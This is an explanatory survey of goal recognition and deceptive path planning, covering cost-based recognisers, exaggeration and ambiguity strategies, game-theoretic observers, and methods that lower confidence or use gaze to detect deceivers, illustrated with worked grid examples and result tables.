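# Goal recognition against deceptive agents, and game models of deceiver and observer

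## Inferring goals from behaviour, and how deceivers exploit it

Goal recognition is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent can be a person, a robot, a vehicle or a program. The observer starts with a list of candidate goals, sees some of the agent's actions, and then either picks one goal or gives each a probability. Airport security staff do this when they try to tell which gate a suspicious passenger is heading for.

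The difficulty of goal recognition depends a good deal on how the agent responds to being watched. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind recognition systems, describe three traditional settings. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or acts as if it were. In intended recognition, the agent knows that someone is watching and tries to make its goal clear. In deceptive recognition, the agent hides its goal or acts as though it had a different one. Such an agent is a deceiver, which knows which candidate goal is real and uses the others as decoys.

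### Recognition by cost

Early systems compared observed actions with stored plans that people had to write in advance. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaces those plans with a model of the world and a planner, a program that finds the most efficient sequence of actions leading to a given goal. Sensible agents tend not to waste effort, so steps that would be a detour on the way to the library but not on the way to the station are evidence that someone is heading for the station.

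For each candidate goal, the observer runs the planner twice. The first run finds the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal and includes all the observed actions, and the second finds the lowest-cost plan that leaves out at least one of them. The cost difference is the first plan's cost minus the second's. It is positive if including all the observed actions makes the goal more costly to reach, and negative if leaving any of them out does.

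To get from costs to probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner suppose that the probability of a course of action falls exponentially with its cost, in proportion to e^(−β × cost), where β is a positive constant. An agent with a given goal either performs the observed actions or does not, so those two probabilities must add up to one. A line of algebra then yields the goal's score, which is the probability of seeing these actions from an agent that has this goal:

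score = 1 / (1 + e^(β × cost difference))

A goal with a lower cost difference gets a higher score. The observer multiplies each score by the goal's prior, the probability it gave that goal before seeing anything, then divides each product by their total so that the results sum to one.

The derivation assumes that an agent is more likely to follow a lower-cost plan than a higher-cost one. It also assumes, as an approximation, that only the lowest-cost plan on each side of the comparison counts. If a goal has four plans tied for the lowest cost and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives a score of one half, whereas counting plans would give one quarter.

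The earlier, 2009 version of the method accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted everything the observer had seen. Ramírez and Geffner show the advantage of the newer, probabilistic version with an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals without taking a shortest path to any of them. The 2009 version would have ruled out all six goals, whereas the probabilistic one ranks them and revises the ranking as the agent moves. Three goals lead at first, two lead after step 7, and after step 11 the only leader is the goal that the agent eventually reaches.

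They also tested the method on six planning domains, including logistics and computer intrusion. With an exact planner and at least half of the agent's actions visible, the hidden goal was among the top-ranked goals in every problem. The behaviour came from optimal and suboptimal plans for the hidden goal, and none of it came from an agent with a reason to mislead.

A small example shows the arithmetic and its weakness. An agent stands on a street grid where each block has a cost of 1. Goal A lies five blocks west and five north, and goal B lies five blocks east and five north, so each is ten blocks away. The priors are equal and β is 1. The agent walks two blocks west. For A the cost difference is 0, because some ten-block routes begin that way and others do not. For B it is 4, because the agent has walked two blocks in the wrong direction and needs two more to undo them. The scores are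 1/(1 + e^0) = 0.5 for A and 1/(1 + e^4) ≈ 0.018 for B. Dividing each score by their sum gives A a probability of about 0.965 and B about 0.035.

Now suppose the agent was heading for B all along. Its four-step detour has made the observer nearly certain of the wrong goal. The agent can prolong this error by walking five blocks north, since each step brings it closer to both goals and leaves both cost differences unchanged. The observer's estimate starts to shift only when the agent turns east.

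| Steps taken | Position relative to the start | Cost difference, A | Cost difference, B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 west | 0 | 2 | 0.807 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 2 west | 0 | 4 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| 7 | 2 west, 5 north | 0 | 4 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 1 west, 5 north | 2 | 4 | 0.869 | 0.131 |
| 9 | 5 north | 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1 east, 5 north | 6 | 4 | 0.121 | 0.879 |

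The whole walk takes 14 steps, and B does not pull ahead until the tenth.

The constant β sets how much weight the observer gives to a detour. After the two steps west, the probability of A would be only 0.555 with β at 0.1, but above 0.999 with β at 2. A low β therefore makes the observer harder to fool, but it also slows recognition of honest agents. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) showed that the formula does not reliably produce less confident probabilities when behaviour turns erratic.

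### Planning a path against the recogniser

A deceiver that knows how the observer scores goals can compute the same scores and choose actions that make them misleading. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* that researchers commonly conceive of deceptive planning as inverting goal recognition in this way. The inversion takes little computation in navigation. Masters and Sardina (2019) proved in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that an observer can rank an agent's possible destinations from its starting point and current location alone, whatever route it took between them. They had surveillance in mind, such as airport staff judging a passenger's likely gate from a single sighting. But a passenger with the same map could work out in advance which gate the staff would suspect from each spot in the terminal.

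*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) supplies the standard vocabulary for such paths. Its motivating example is a convoy that escorts a VIP to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to learn which one before sending an assassin. A step is truthful if, at that location, the observer gives the real goal a higher probability than any other candidate. Every other step is deceptive, including one where the real goal ties for most likely, so a deceptive step need not point the observer to a wrong answer. Following a general theory of deception developed by military strategists, the paper distinguishes simulation from dissimulation. In simulation, or showing the false, some decoy is strictly likelier than the real goal. In dissimulation, or hiding the real, the real goal merely fails to stand out.

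Any path that the observer can watch to its end must finish truthfully, because the observer sees where the agent stops. Each such path therefore has a last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful. Masters and Sardina want this point to come as late as possible, but they don't measure lateness by counting steps, since an agent could take many steps around a decoy without getting nearer to its real goal. They instead measure progress as the lowest path cost from the start to the real goal, minus the lowest path cost from the last deceptive point to that goal. The second term measures how far the agent must travel with its purpose exposed.

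The map sets a limit on how small that distance can be. For each decoy, the calculation adds the distance from the decoy to the real goal and the distance from the start to the real goal, subtracts the distance from the start to the decoy, and halves the result. The smallest result over all decoys is a radius around the real goal inside which every step is truthful. In the street grid it is (10 + 10 − 10)/2 = 5. The 14-step walk reaches that limit, because its last deceptive point, five blocks north of the start, is five steps from B.

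A simpler route does just as well by this measure. The agent can walk five blocks north and then five blocks east, which takes ten steps, the minimum. The two goals stay tied until the turn, and the last deceptive point is the same. The four extra steps in the longer route make the observer confident in the wrong goal, rather than evenly split between the two.

Masters and Sardina compared strategies on 50 problems built from video-game maps, each with three added decoys. They checked each path at intervals up to the edge of the radius. Going to a decoy first and then to the real goal was deceptive at every check, but the average path cost was 375, against 216 for the shortest path. A search that discarded every truthful location was also deceptive at every check, with a path cost of 249, about 15% above the shortest. Shortest paths, which were not meant to deceive, still counted as deceptive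 40% of the time at the halfway check, so some of what the definition counts as deception is only the result of goals lying in similar directions.

They also point out that a person who sees the convoy reach a decoy and drive on knows at once that the decoy was not its destination. A cost-based recogniser has no rule for making this inference, and it keeps ranking the decoy as the most likely goal until the convoy is well on its way to the real one.

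### Exaggeration and ambiguity

Roboticists have also studied this problem in movement. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, asked six novices and a professional animator to draw paths by which a disc-shaped robot could hide which of several objects it was heading for. In 67% of cases the novices exaggerated, sending the robot conspicuously towards a decoy before turning it to the real goal. In 14% they switched back and forth between goals, and in about 5% they kept the motion ambiguous, so no goal stood out until late.

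Dragan and colleagues then turned these habits into optimisation problems. In their model, which closely resembles the cost formula, the observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently and judges how likely each goal is by comparing the cost of reaching it via the motion so far with the cost of going there directly. To exaggerate, the robot picks the trajectory that maximises the sum of the decoy's probability over the whole motion. To stay ambiguous, it minimises the gap between the probabilities of the two leading goals.

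They showed the resulting motions to 313 people online, stopping the video at different moments to ask where the robot was going. Exaggeration misled viewers most, followed by ambiguity, then switching. In another of their studies, exaggeration fooled every participant at the first encounter, and ambiguity fooled about 40% of them. The viewers who produced that ordering had no particular reason to expect a trick, and it may not hold for others. In a related study where volunteers reached for objects by hand, one remarked that in a game an exaggerated movement would itself make the opponent suspicious.

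*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) extends the two strategies to settings where actions have uncertain results. It attaches a penalty to each location, and the agent minimises the total. For exaggeration, the penalty grows with the real goal's lead in probability over the most likely decoy; for ambiguity, it grows with the differences in probability between all pairs of goals. Another parameter sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. As this grows without limit, the observer considers every goal equally likely whatever the agent does. The agent then cannot mislead it and might as well take the shortest path, as it does in the experiments. This immunity to deception has little value, because such an observer cannot learn anything from an honest agent either.

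Exaggeration and ambiguity remain the main practical strategies. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) write that several lines of work have converged on these strategies, and use them in a planner that looks only a few steps ahead and can change its level of deception along the way. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) considers an agent that wants to inform one observer and mislead another. When the agent heads for a decoy, the modelled observer is close to 100% confident in the wrong goal for several time steps midway through the route.

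### The naive observer

All of these results depend on the kind of observer. Masters and Sardina state explicitly that their observer is naive, meaning that it does not expect deception. Masters and Vered define a naive observer as one that always believes it is in the keyhole setting, and they find that work on deceptive planning commonly assumes such an observer. A strategic observer knows that the agent may be deceiving it and takes this into account when interpreting the agent's behaviour and choosing a response.

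Masters and Sardina defend their assumption for one-time or first-time encounters, and concede that an observer who met the same agent repeatedly might adapt. The defence is partly convincing, because a stranger who takes a detour usually isn't trying to deceive anyone, and an observer that suspected everyone would often be wrong. The defence is weaker for the convoy, where the enemy has good reason to expect a feint even the first time.

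Researchers have nonetheless kept this assumption. Fang and colleagues model the adversary as a passive observer who expects optimal paths. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing methods cover a single encounter with an observer that does not learn, and that cost-based recognisers are natural observer models for some of them. Liu and colleagues point out that the observer may be naive, fully aware of the deception, or somewhere in between, so a deceiver's plan based on one model of the observer is optimal only if that model is right.

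Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, also criticise earlier work for treating deception as a one-sided optimisation by an agent that knows the observer's method, and for usually scoring success by what the observer believes. In most conflicts, a belief matters only through its effect on what the observer does. If a defender would guard two sites equally at any probability between 0.3 and 0.7 that the first is the target, lowering its estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 gains the attacker nothing.

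### Terms from game theory

Once the observer reasons about the deceiver, each side's best choice depends on the other's, and the natural language for that is game theory.

A player's type is its private information. In the street grid, the deceiver has two possible types, bound for A and bound for B. The prior is the probability of each type before anyone moves, say one half each, and both players are usually assumed to know it.

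Dragan and colleagues describe a simple game in which a robot signals one of two goals, either truthfully or falsely, and a human either trusts the signal or assumes the opposite. The human gains 1 for inferring the real goal and loses 1 otherwise, and the robot's payoffs are the reverse. The robot's best mixed strategy, meaning a random choice among actions with set probabilities, is to lie half of the time.

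The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses. Its value is the average payoff that each side can guarantee itself against the best possible opponent. Here the value is 0. If the robot lies half the time, trusting it and distrusting it both yield an average payoff of 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. In the equilibrium of the robot game, both players choose at random with equal odds. There is no equilibrium in which the robot always lies, since the human could then win every round by distrusting every signal.

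Commitment means that one player fixes its strategy first and the other sees it before responding. For example, harbour police commit when they patrol at random with fixed odds, which smugglers can learn by watching for a few weeks. Games with this order of play are called Stackelberg games.

A naive observer judges a step by how inefficient it would be for an agent heading to each goal. A strategic observer instead considers how likely each type of agent would be to take the step, given that type's strategy, and applies Bayes' rule, which is how Rostobaya and colleagues update the defender's beliefs. In the earlier example of walking two blocks west, if agents bound for A always begin that way and agents bound for B do so half the time as a feint, the probability of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, far below the earlier figure of 0.965. If agents bound for B always feint, the walk west carries no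 information and the estimate stays at 1/2. This method requires the observer to know the deceiver's strategy, which in turn depends on how the observer will respond.

An observer that expects deception can respond in four ways. It can keep its recogniser but give it a better model of imperfect agents, so that strange behaviour lowers the recogniser's confidence or is identified as a familiar kind of mistake. It can treat the encounter as a game and play an equilibrium strategy. It can model players who misperceive the game they are in. Or it can intervene, either by changing the setting so that goals become apparent earlier or by acting in ways that lead the agent to reveal its real goal.

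## Lowering confidence when behaviour fits no goal well

The smallest change an observer can make is to trust its existing recogniser less when the agent's behaviour makes little sense. If someone heads for the library, then the station, then the library again, a sensible observer becomes unsure of both. Masters and Sardina develop this idea in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, and *Expecting the unexpected* (2021) is the journal version. They use "rational" to mean sensitive to cost, so their irrational agents include deceivers as well as people who are drunk or who have costs the observer doesn't know about. The observer doesn't need to work out which kind of agent it is watching. Its confidence should fall as the behaviour gets stranger, until in the extreme case it considers all the goals equally likely.

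### Behaviour that is wasteful whatever the goal

Whether an action wastes effort depends on the goal, so an observer cannot simply measure wasted effort. Masters and Sardina give the example of a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasteful if the cook wants eggs but efficient if the cook wants potatoes. But heating the oven helps with none of the three dishes, and a cook who gets out the frying pan, peels potatoes and opens a can of soup is wasting effort whichever dish is the real goal.

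For each candidate goal, they find the lowest cost of a plan that reaches it and includes the observed actions. One sequence of observations is strictly less rational than another if this cost is higher for every candidate goal, and uniformly less rational if the increase is also the same for every goal. The simplest case of the latter is walking in a circle, which adds the circle's length to every plan. A zigzag is also uniformly less rational than a direct route if both make the same progress towards every goal.

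### Two anomalies

Masters and Sardina prove that, under Ramírez and Geffner's standard formula, uniformly less rational behaviour wrongly makes the observer more confident in whichever goal already seems most likely.

The street grid from the previous section shows how this happens. After the agent walks two blocks west, the cost differences are 0 for A and 4 for B, and the probability of A is 0.965. If the agent then walks one block south and comes straight back, this pointless detour adds 2 to both cost differences, and the probability of A rises to 0.980. Further detours raise it towards a limit of 0.982.

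Confidence in A rises because of the 1 in the denominator of the score, 1 / (1 + e^(β × cost difference)). Without it, adding the same amount to every cost difference would shrink all the scores by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. The extra 1 reduces the leading goal's score by the largest proportion. Before the excursion, the exponential is 1 for A, so the extra 1 halves A's score, while the exponential for B is about 55, so B's score hardly changes. As the agent wastes more steps, both exponentials grow and the extra 1 has less effect on A's score. The increase in confidence is small here, and the more serious fault is that confidence does not fall.

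The other anomaly affects a formula that Vered, Kaminka and Biham designed for continuous motion. The formula scores each goal by dividing the optimal cost of reaching it from the start by the lowest cost of reaching it through the observations. Masters and Sardina prove that, given enough uniformly wasted effort, a more distant goal eventually scores higher than a nearer one.

Suppose goal B were ten blocks east and ten north, twice as far away as A. After two blocks west, A scores 10/10 = 1 and B scores 20/24 ≈ 0.83. Three pointless excursions of two blocks each then lower A's score to 10/16 ≈ 0.63 and B's to 20/30 ≈ 0.67. B now leads, although the agent has got no closer to it. In an example from Masters and Sardina, an agent raises the probability of the furthest of three goals from 0.333 to 0.370 just by circling back to its starting cell twice.

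This formula also produces low confidence when an agent is efficient. In the same example, when an agent is well along an optimal path to one goal, the formula assigns that goal a probability of only 0.45, so an alarm set to trigger above one half would not go off.

### Letting behaviour set β

The ratio in the Vered formula is still useful as a measure of waste. Masters and Sardina define the rationality measure as the highest value of this ratio across the candidate goals:

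rationality measure = max over goals of (optimal cost from the start / lowest cost through the observations)

The measure uses the highest ratio across all goals, so it is 1 if the observed actions fit an optimal plan for at least one goal and lower otherwise.

Their self-modulating formula removes the extra 1 from the score and uses the measure to set β:

score = e^(−β × cost difference), where β = (rationality measure)^γ

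The observer's designer chooses γ, a positive constant that controls how quickly confidence drops. When the measure is 0.8, β is 0.64 if γ is 2 and about 0.33 if γ is 5. The optimal costs from the start don't depend on what the agent does, so the observer can compute them in advance and adjust β without delay.

Masters and Sardina test the formula on an agent in an 11-by-11 grid with three goals. The agent follows an optimal path towards goal 1 until it reaches a certain cell, then repeatedly loops back to it. The table gives the probability of goal 1 on successive visits to that cell, with γ set to 2.

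| Visit to the cell | Standard formula, β = 0.1 | Self-modulating formula | Its value of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.984 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.430 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.482 | 0.338 | 0.005 |

By the tenth visit, the self-modulating formula gives all three goals probabilities within about 0.01 of one another. The standard formula's probabilities have become more confident, even though the agent has only walked in circles.

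In their second example, the agent sets out the same way, then veers off and zigzags across the grid. The most probable goal changes at each of the five points where they calculate the probabilities.

| Point on the path | Leading goal | Its probability, standard formula (β = 1) | Its probability, self-modulating formula | β in the self-modulating formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 1 |
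| w | 3 | 0.984 | 0.628 | 0.226 |
| x | 2 | 0.605 | 0.389 | 0.172 |
| y | 1 | 0.995 | 0.602 | 0.153 |
| z | 3 | 0.607 | 0.364 | 0.072 |

An observer using the standard formula would be almost certain of goal 1, then of goal 3, then of goal 1 again. If it sent guards to a goal whenever that goal's probability passed 0.9, it would send them out three times. With the self-modulating formula, it would send them out only once, to goal 1.

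Confidence can rise even when β drops. Between x and y the agent moves towards goal 1, and this evidence outweighs the drop in β. Masters and Sardina state a theorem that strictly less rational behaviour always narrows the gap in probability between any two distinguishable goals, but their own looping example contradicts it. The gap between goals 2 and 3 grows from 0.016 to 0.156 on the second visit, because goal 2 gains more of goal 1's lost probability than goal 3 does. The formula does imply a weaker claim, that the ratio between any two goals' probabilities moves towards 1 when the waste is uniform.

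With equal priors, the self-modulating formula also ranks the goals in the same order as the standard formula and changes only their probabilities, so the observer's best guess is no better than before. (With unequal priors, a fall in β gives the priors more influence, so a goal that was likely from the outset can return to first place.) Both formulas can go on favouring a decoy that the agent has visited and left. If the agent in the street grid walks all the way to A and then three blocks east towards B, the standard formula with β at 1 gives A a probability of 0.98, and the self-modulating formula still gives it 0.83.

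### A deceiver that wastes nothing until the turn

The rationality measure detects waste, but a deceiver can avoid visible waste for a long time by following an optimal path to a decoy. For example, the first seven steps of the 14-step walk from the previous section fit an optimal path to A. The table compares the two formulas on that walk, again with γ = 2.

| Steps taken | Rationality measure | β in the self-modulating formula | Probability of A, standard formula (β = 1) | Probability of A, self-modulating formula |
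|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 0.869 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.121 | 0.265 |
| 11 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.018 | 0.115 |

The measure stays at 1 for the first seven steps, and the observer is slightly more confident in the decoy than it would be with the standard formula. Lower confidence helps at step 8, when the agent has turned but the observer still rates A most likely. From step 10 it does harm, because the agent is now heading openly for B but the earlier detour keeps β at 0.510 for the rest of the walk. The observer is therefore slower to accept that B is the real goal. Masters and Sardina leave to future work how an observer should regain confidence when an erratic agent seems to be back on track.

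The simpler route, five blocks north and then five east, works even better for the deceiver. It is an optimal path to B, so the measure is 1 throughout, and nothing about the route suggests that the agent chose it to hide its goal.

Masters and Sardina suggest that a recogniser could flag possible deceit when confidence drops below a set level. On the 14-step walk, a threshold of 0.8 would raise this flag at step 9, when the two goals are already level. They also suggest recording an agent's measure, so that a low value could prompt extra surveillance, perhaps by a person, the next time the agent appears. They don't develop this into a method. Cao and colleagues note that work on recognisers that relax the assumption of optimal behaviour has not dealt with repeated encounters with an adversary.

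How much protection the approach gives therefore depends on how deceivers behave. Masters and Sardina cite a study by Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson in which people who drew paths meant to deceive typically chose very inefficient ones, such as spirals and zigzags. But most of the novices in the study by Dragan and colleagues sent their robot towards a decoy, and a deceiver that knows about the rationality measure has good reason to head for a decoy too, as efficiently as it can.

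### Inferring confidence along with the goal

Roboticists have a Bayesian version of the same idea, in which the observer treats β as another unknown and infers it from the agent's movements instead of calculating it from a ratio. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* to help a small flying robot avoid a person walking through a room.

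The robot assumes the probability of each movement is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is higher for movements that lead more directly to the goal. It starts with a probability for every combination of goal and β. After each movement, it multiplies each of these by the probability of that movement under that combination, then rescales the results to sum to one. A direct step towards a known goal makes that goal and a high β more probable. A step that suits none of the goals makes a low β more probable, and the robot's predictions of where the person will go next spread out.

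Fisac and colleagues interpret β as the robot's confidence in its own model and make no claim about whether the person is rational. Someone who steps around a coffee spill looks irrational to a robot that can't see the spill. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulation, comparing a robot that inferred β with robots whose β was fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people had to avoid a spill the robot didn't know about, the robot that inferred β generally kept further away from them and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a place that wasn't on the robot's list of goals, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one inferring β was several seconds faster.

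This method also lets the robot regain confidence. Between observations, the robot moves its probabilities for the different values of β slightly closer together, so older behaviour gradually loses its influence. If an agent wandered earlier but now walks directly towards a goal, the robot can come to favour a high β again. The rationality measure has no such mechanism, because it always uses the whole path.

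The method has since become fast enough for crowded spaces. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) infer goals and β jointly and update their predictions 125 times a second on a graphics processor. They demonstrate the method with a robot moving among several people with different destinations.

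Even a fast observer needs some evidence before it can tell that its model is wrong. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates how soon a robot could become 90% sure that its model did not explain a pedestrian's behaviour. The model assumed that the pedestrian was walking to the door of a bookshop. If the robot began undecided about the model, the shortest possible time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the pedestrian started. It was longest in cramped parts of the shop, where every available direction was consistent with heading for the door, and it increased when the robot initially trusted its model more. These times assume that the pedestrian moves in whatever way exposes the error soonest, whereas a deceiver would move in ways that hide the error for longer.

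Bajcsy and colleagues also computed the path that would keep an observer with a fixed β from identifying a pedestrian's goal for as long as possible. It was a zigzag, the kind of path that makes an observer that adapts β less confident. But they allowed only movements that were reasonably likely for someone heading to the real goal, which limited how far the pedestrian could go towards a decoy.

An experiment with changing goals separates the benefit of adjusting confidence from the benefit of finding the right goal. In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) simulated 500 journeys on a map with 45 candidate goals. The traveller picked a new destination every 30 to 100 steps and kept to the shortest path more closely on some stretches than on others. They compared four observers by the average probability each gave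 to the traveller's current goal.

| Observer | Average probability of the current goal |
|---|---|
| Assumes one goal and a fixed β | 0.17 |
| Estimates β but assumes one goal | 0.16 |
| Allows the goal to change but keeps β fixed | 0.31 |
| Estimates β and allows the goal to change | 0.34 |

Estimating β did not help the observer find the goal unless the observer also allowed for changes of goal. It did improve forecasts of the traveller's next positions, because the observer was less often confident about the wrong place. A fixed β that was too high for an erratic traveller could make the observer's probabilities swing sharply from one step to the next, and estimating β steadied them.

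The travellers in this experiment were not trying to deceive anyone, but an agent that abandons a decoy moves much like one that has changed its mind. An observer that allows for changes of goal should therefore recover sooner after the agent turns away from the decoy. Before then it has no advantage, because the agent's path still fits the decoy perfectly.

When confidence falls, the observer learns only that its model fits the behaviour badly. Masters and Vered point out that observers usually judge efficiency by their own estimate of costs, so an agent that is optimal by its own costs can look irrational. They also distinguish wasteful behaviour from noise, meaning reports of events that never happened. A false sighting can also lower the rationality measure, because any plan that fits the observations must then include a detour the agent never made. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*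 (2023) adds that an agent that seems irrational may be acting rationally to deceive. Low confidence is therefore more useful as a sign of deceit when the observer can rule out the other explanations.

A low β also treats every departure from efficiency as random, whereas real agents often err in consistent ways. The survey cites research in which modelling irrational behaviour only as noise led to much worse performance. An observer that has learned from examples of imperfect behaviour may recognise the goal behind an inefficient path, while the self-modulating formula can only lower the observer's confidence.

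## Modelling how agents actually depart from optimal plans

An observer that knows an agent's habits can learn from a detour, or from the choice between two equally short routes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone leaving home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally quick, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. One day they set off east. An observer that assumes only efficiency considers both destinations equally likely, because each step east brings the person closer to both, but one that knows the person's habit infers that they are going to work.

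The rationality measure is no help here, since the person wastes no effort and it stays at 1.

### Learning one policy per goal

GRAIL replaces the planner with recorded examples. For each candidate goal, the observer collects paths from agents that were pursuing that goal and trains a policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) to imitate them. Given a new path, the observer compares each action with the one each policy gives for the same situation, squares the differences and averages them over the path. It then picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average.

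Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the policies. The simplest, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the recorded action in each situation. The other two, GAIL and AIRL, train the policy against a second program that tries to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recorded behaviour.

For comparison they used the recogniser from *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022). It uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to learn how valuable each action is to an agent trying to reach a given goal quickly. It needs no hand-written model of the world, but it still relies on the agent behaving efficiently.

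The main test used a 9-by-9 grid with up to six goals. Elhadad and colleagues generated ten paths per goal, seven for training and three for testing. To make paths inefficient, they had the agent turn on the spot before every move, without changing its route. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how often the recogniser is right when it names a goal with the share of that goal's cases it finds.

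| Goals | Share of path seen | Inefficient paths, Q-learning | Inefficient paths, cloning | Efficient paths, Q-learning | Efficient paths, cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

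On inefficient paths, cloning has its largest lead with six goals and 30% of the path visible, where it scores 0.84 against the baseline's 0.57. With two goals, the baseline is slightly ahead at 10% visibility and level with cloning at 20%. On efficient paths, the baseline beats cloning at every combination of goals and visibility, although the GAIL version scores higher than the baseline when there are six goals. Scores vary a lot between tasks. Over ten tasks, the standard deviation is 0.17 for the 0.84 score and 0.26 for the 0.57 score.

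In a version of the park example, all three kinds of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly after seeing 20% to 40% of the path. The baseline's F1 was between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing between the two goals.

These tests favour GRAIL, because the test paths have the same artificial quirk as the training paths. They show that knowing an agent's habits helps a lot, but they don't measure how regular real people's habits are. The observer also needs examples for every goal (seven on the grid, and 150 in a second test with a simulated robot arm). A related system, *GRAML*, can adapt to a new goal from a single example. It trains a neural network to place paths to the same goal close together and paths to different goals far apart.

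### Limited planners and remembered paths

An observer without examples can instead model why agents are inefficient. One common reason is that planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it has considered a randomly chosen number of possible situations, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer extends these plans and gives more weight to the guesses that match the agent's moves.

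Their main example is a maze with locked doors, three gems and single-use keys. In one run, the agent sets off with one key, then turns back for another that it needs to reach the blue gem. The observer's inference then switches to the blue gem. A rival model that attributes inefficiency to random actions still favours the yellow gem, because it assigns a fairly high probability to the agent undoing an earlier step. In another run, the agent uses its first key too early and can no longer reach the gem it wants. Recognisers that assume every goal is achievable cannot explain this, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer still identifies the gem.

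They also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal on ten such paths. The answers had a correlation of 0.89 with their model's and 0.51 with the rival's. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that people expect others to plan imperfectly.

People also seem to use what they remember of an agent's earlier movements. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) analyses an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush, in which 30 people watched a robot arm reach for one of two goals and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. Each person saw 14 paths, from straight to very curved. For each goal, people tended to respond fastest to the path that stayed furthest from the other goal. For one goal this path was straight, but for the other it was the least efficient path in the set. They were slowest to respond to paths that partly overlapped a path to the other goal.

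Three cost-based recognisers, including Ramírez and Geffner's, explained at most 39% of the variation in response times. A recogniser that also compared the movement with a library of known paths explained 69%. The paper suggests that participants built up such a library during the experiment, which would explain why overlaps with paths not on screen slowed them down. This is still a conjecture, because the model had the whole library from the start and the comparison covers only one task.

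### Watching where deceivers look

The agents in these studies had no reason to mislead anyone. In *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, Le, Singh and Miller (2021) studied people who did, and let the observer use their gaze as well as their actions as evidence. An earlier recogniser had combined the two on the assumption that people look at what they want. Someone who knows about the eye tracker can exploit that assumption by staring at a decoy.

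Le and colleagues therefore treat a long stare as suspicious. They give each goal an honesty degree that depends on how long the person has looked at it:

honesty degree = 1 / (1 + e^(0.05 × (looking time in milliseconds − 350)))

The honesty degree is 0.92 at 300 milliseconds and 0.08 at 400. When it is low, the model assigns some of the looking time to other goals that the person could be watching with their peripheral vision. It then multiplies each goal's share of the gaze by its honesty degree and by a score based on cost difference.

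They tested the model on two games. In the first, 30 people steered a vehicle carrying a VIP across a grid with three to six possible destinations. They played ten maps normally, ten while trying to disguise their route, and ten while trying to disguise both their route and gaze. In the second, 40 people played Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players compete to claim railway routes and can block a rival whose plans they guess. Some didn't know that their opponent could see where they were looking, while others knew and tried to mislead. The table gives the average probability that each recogniser assigned to the player's real goal.

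| Game and behaviour | Actions only | Actions and gaze, assuming honest gaze | Actions and gaze, allowing for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, honest | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grid, deceptive route | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Grid, deceptive route and gaze | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Ticket to Ride, natural gaze | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Ticket to Ride, deceptive gaze | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

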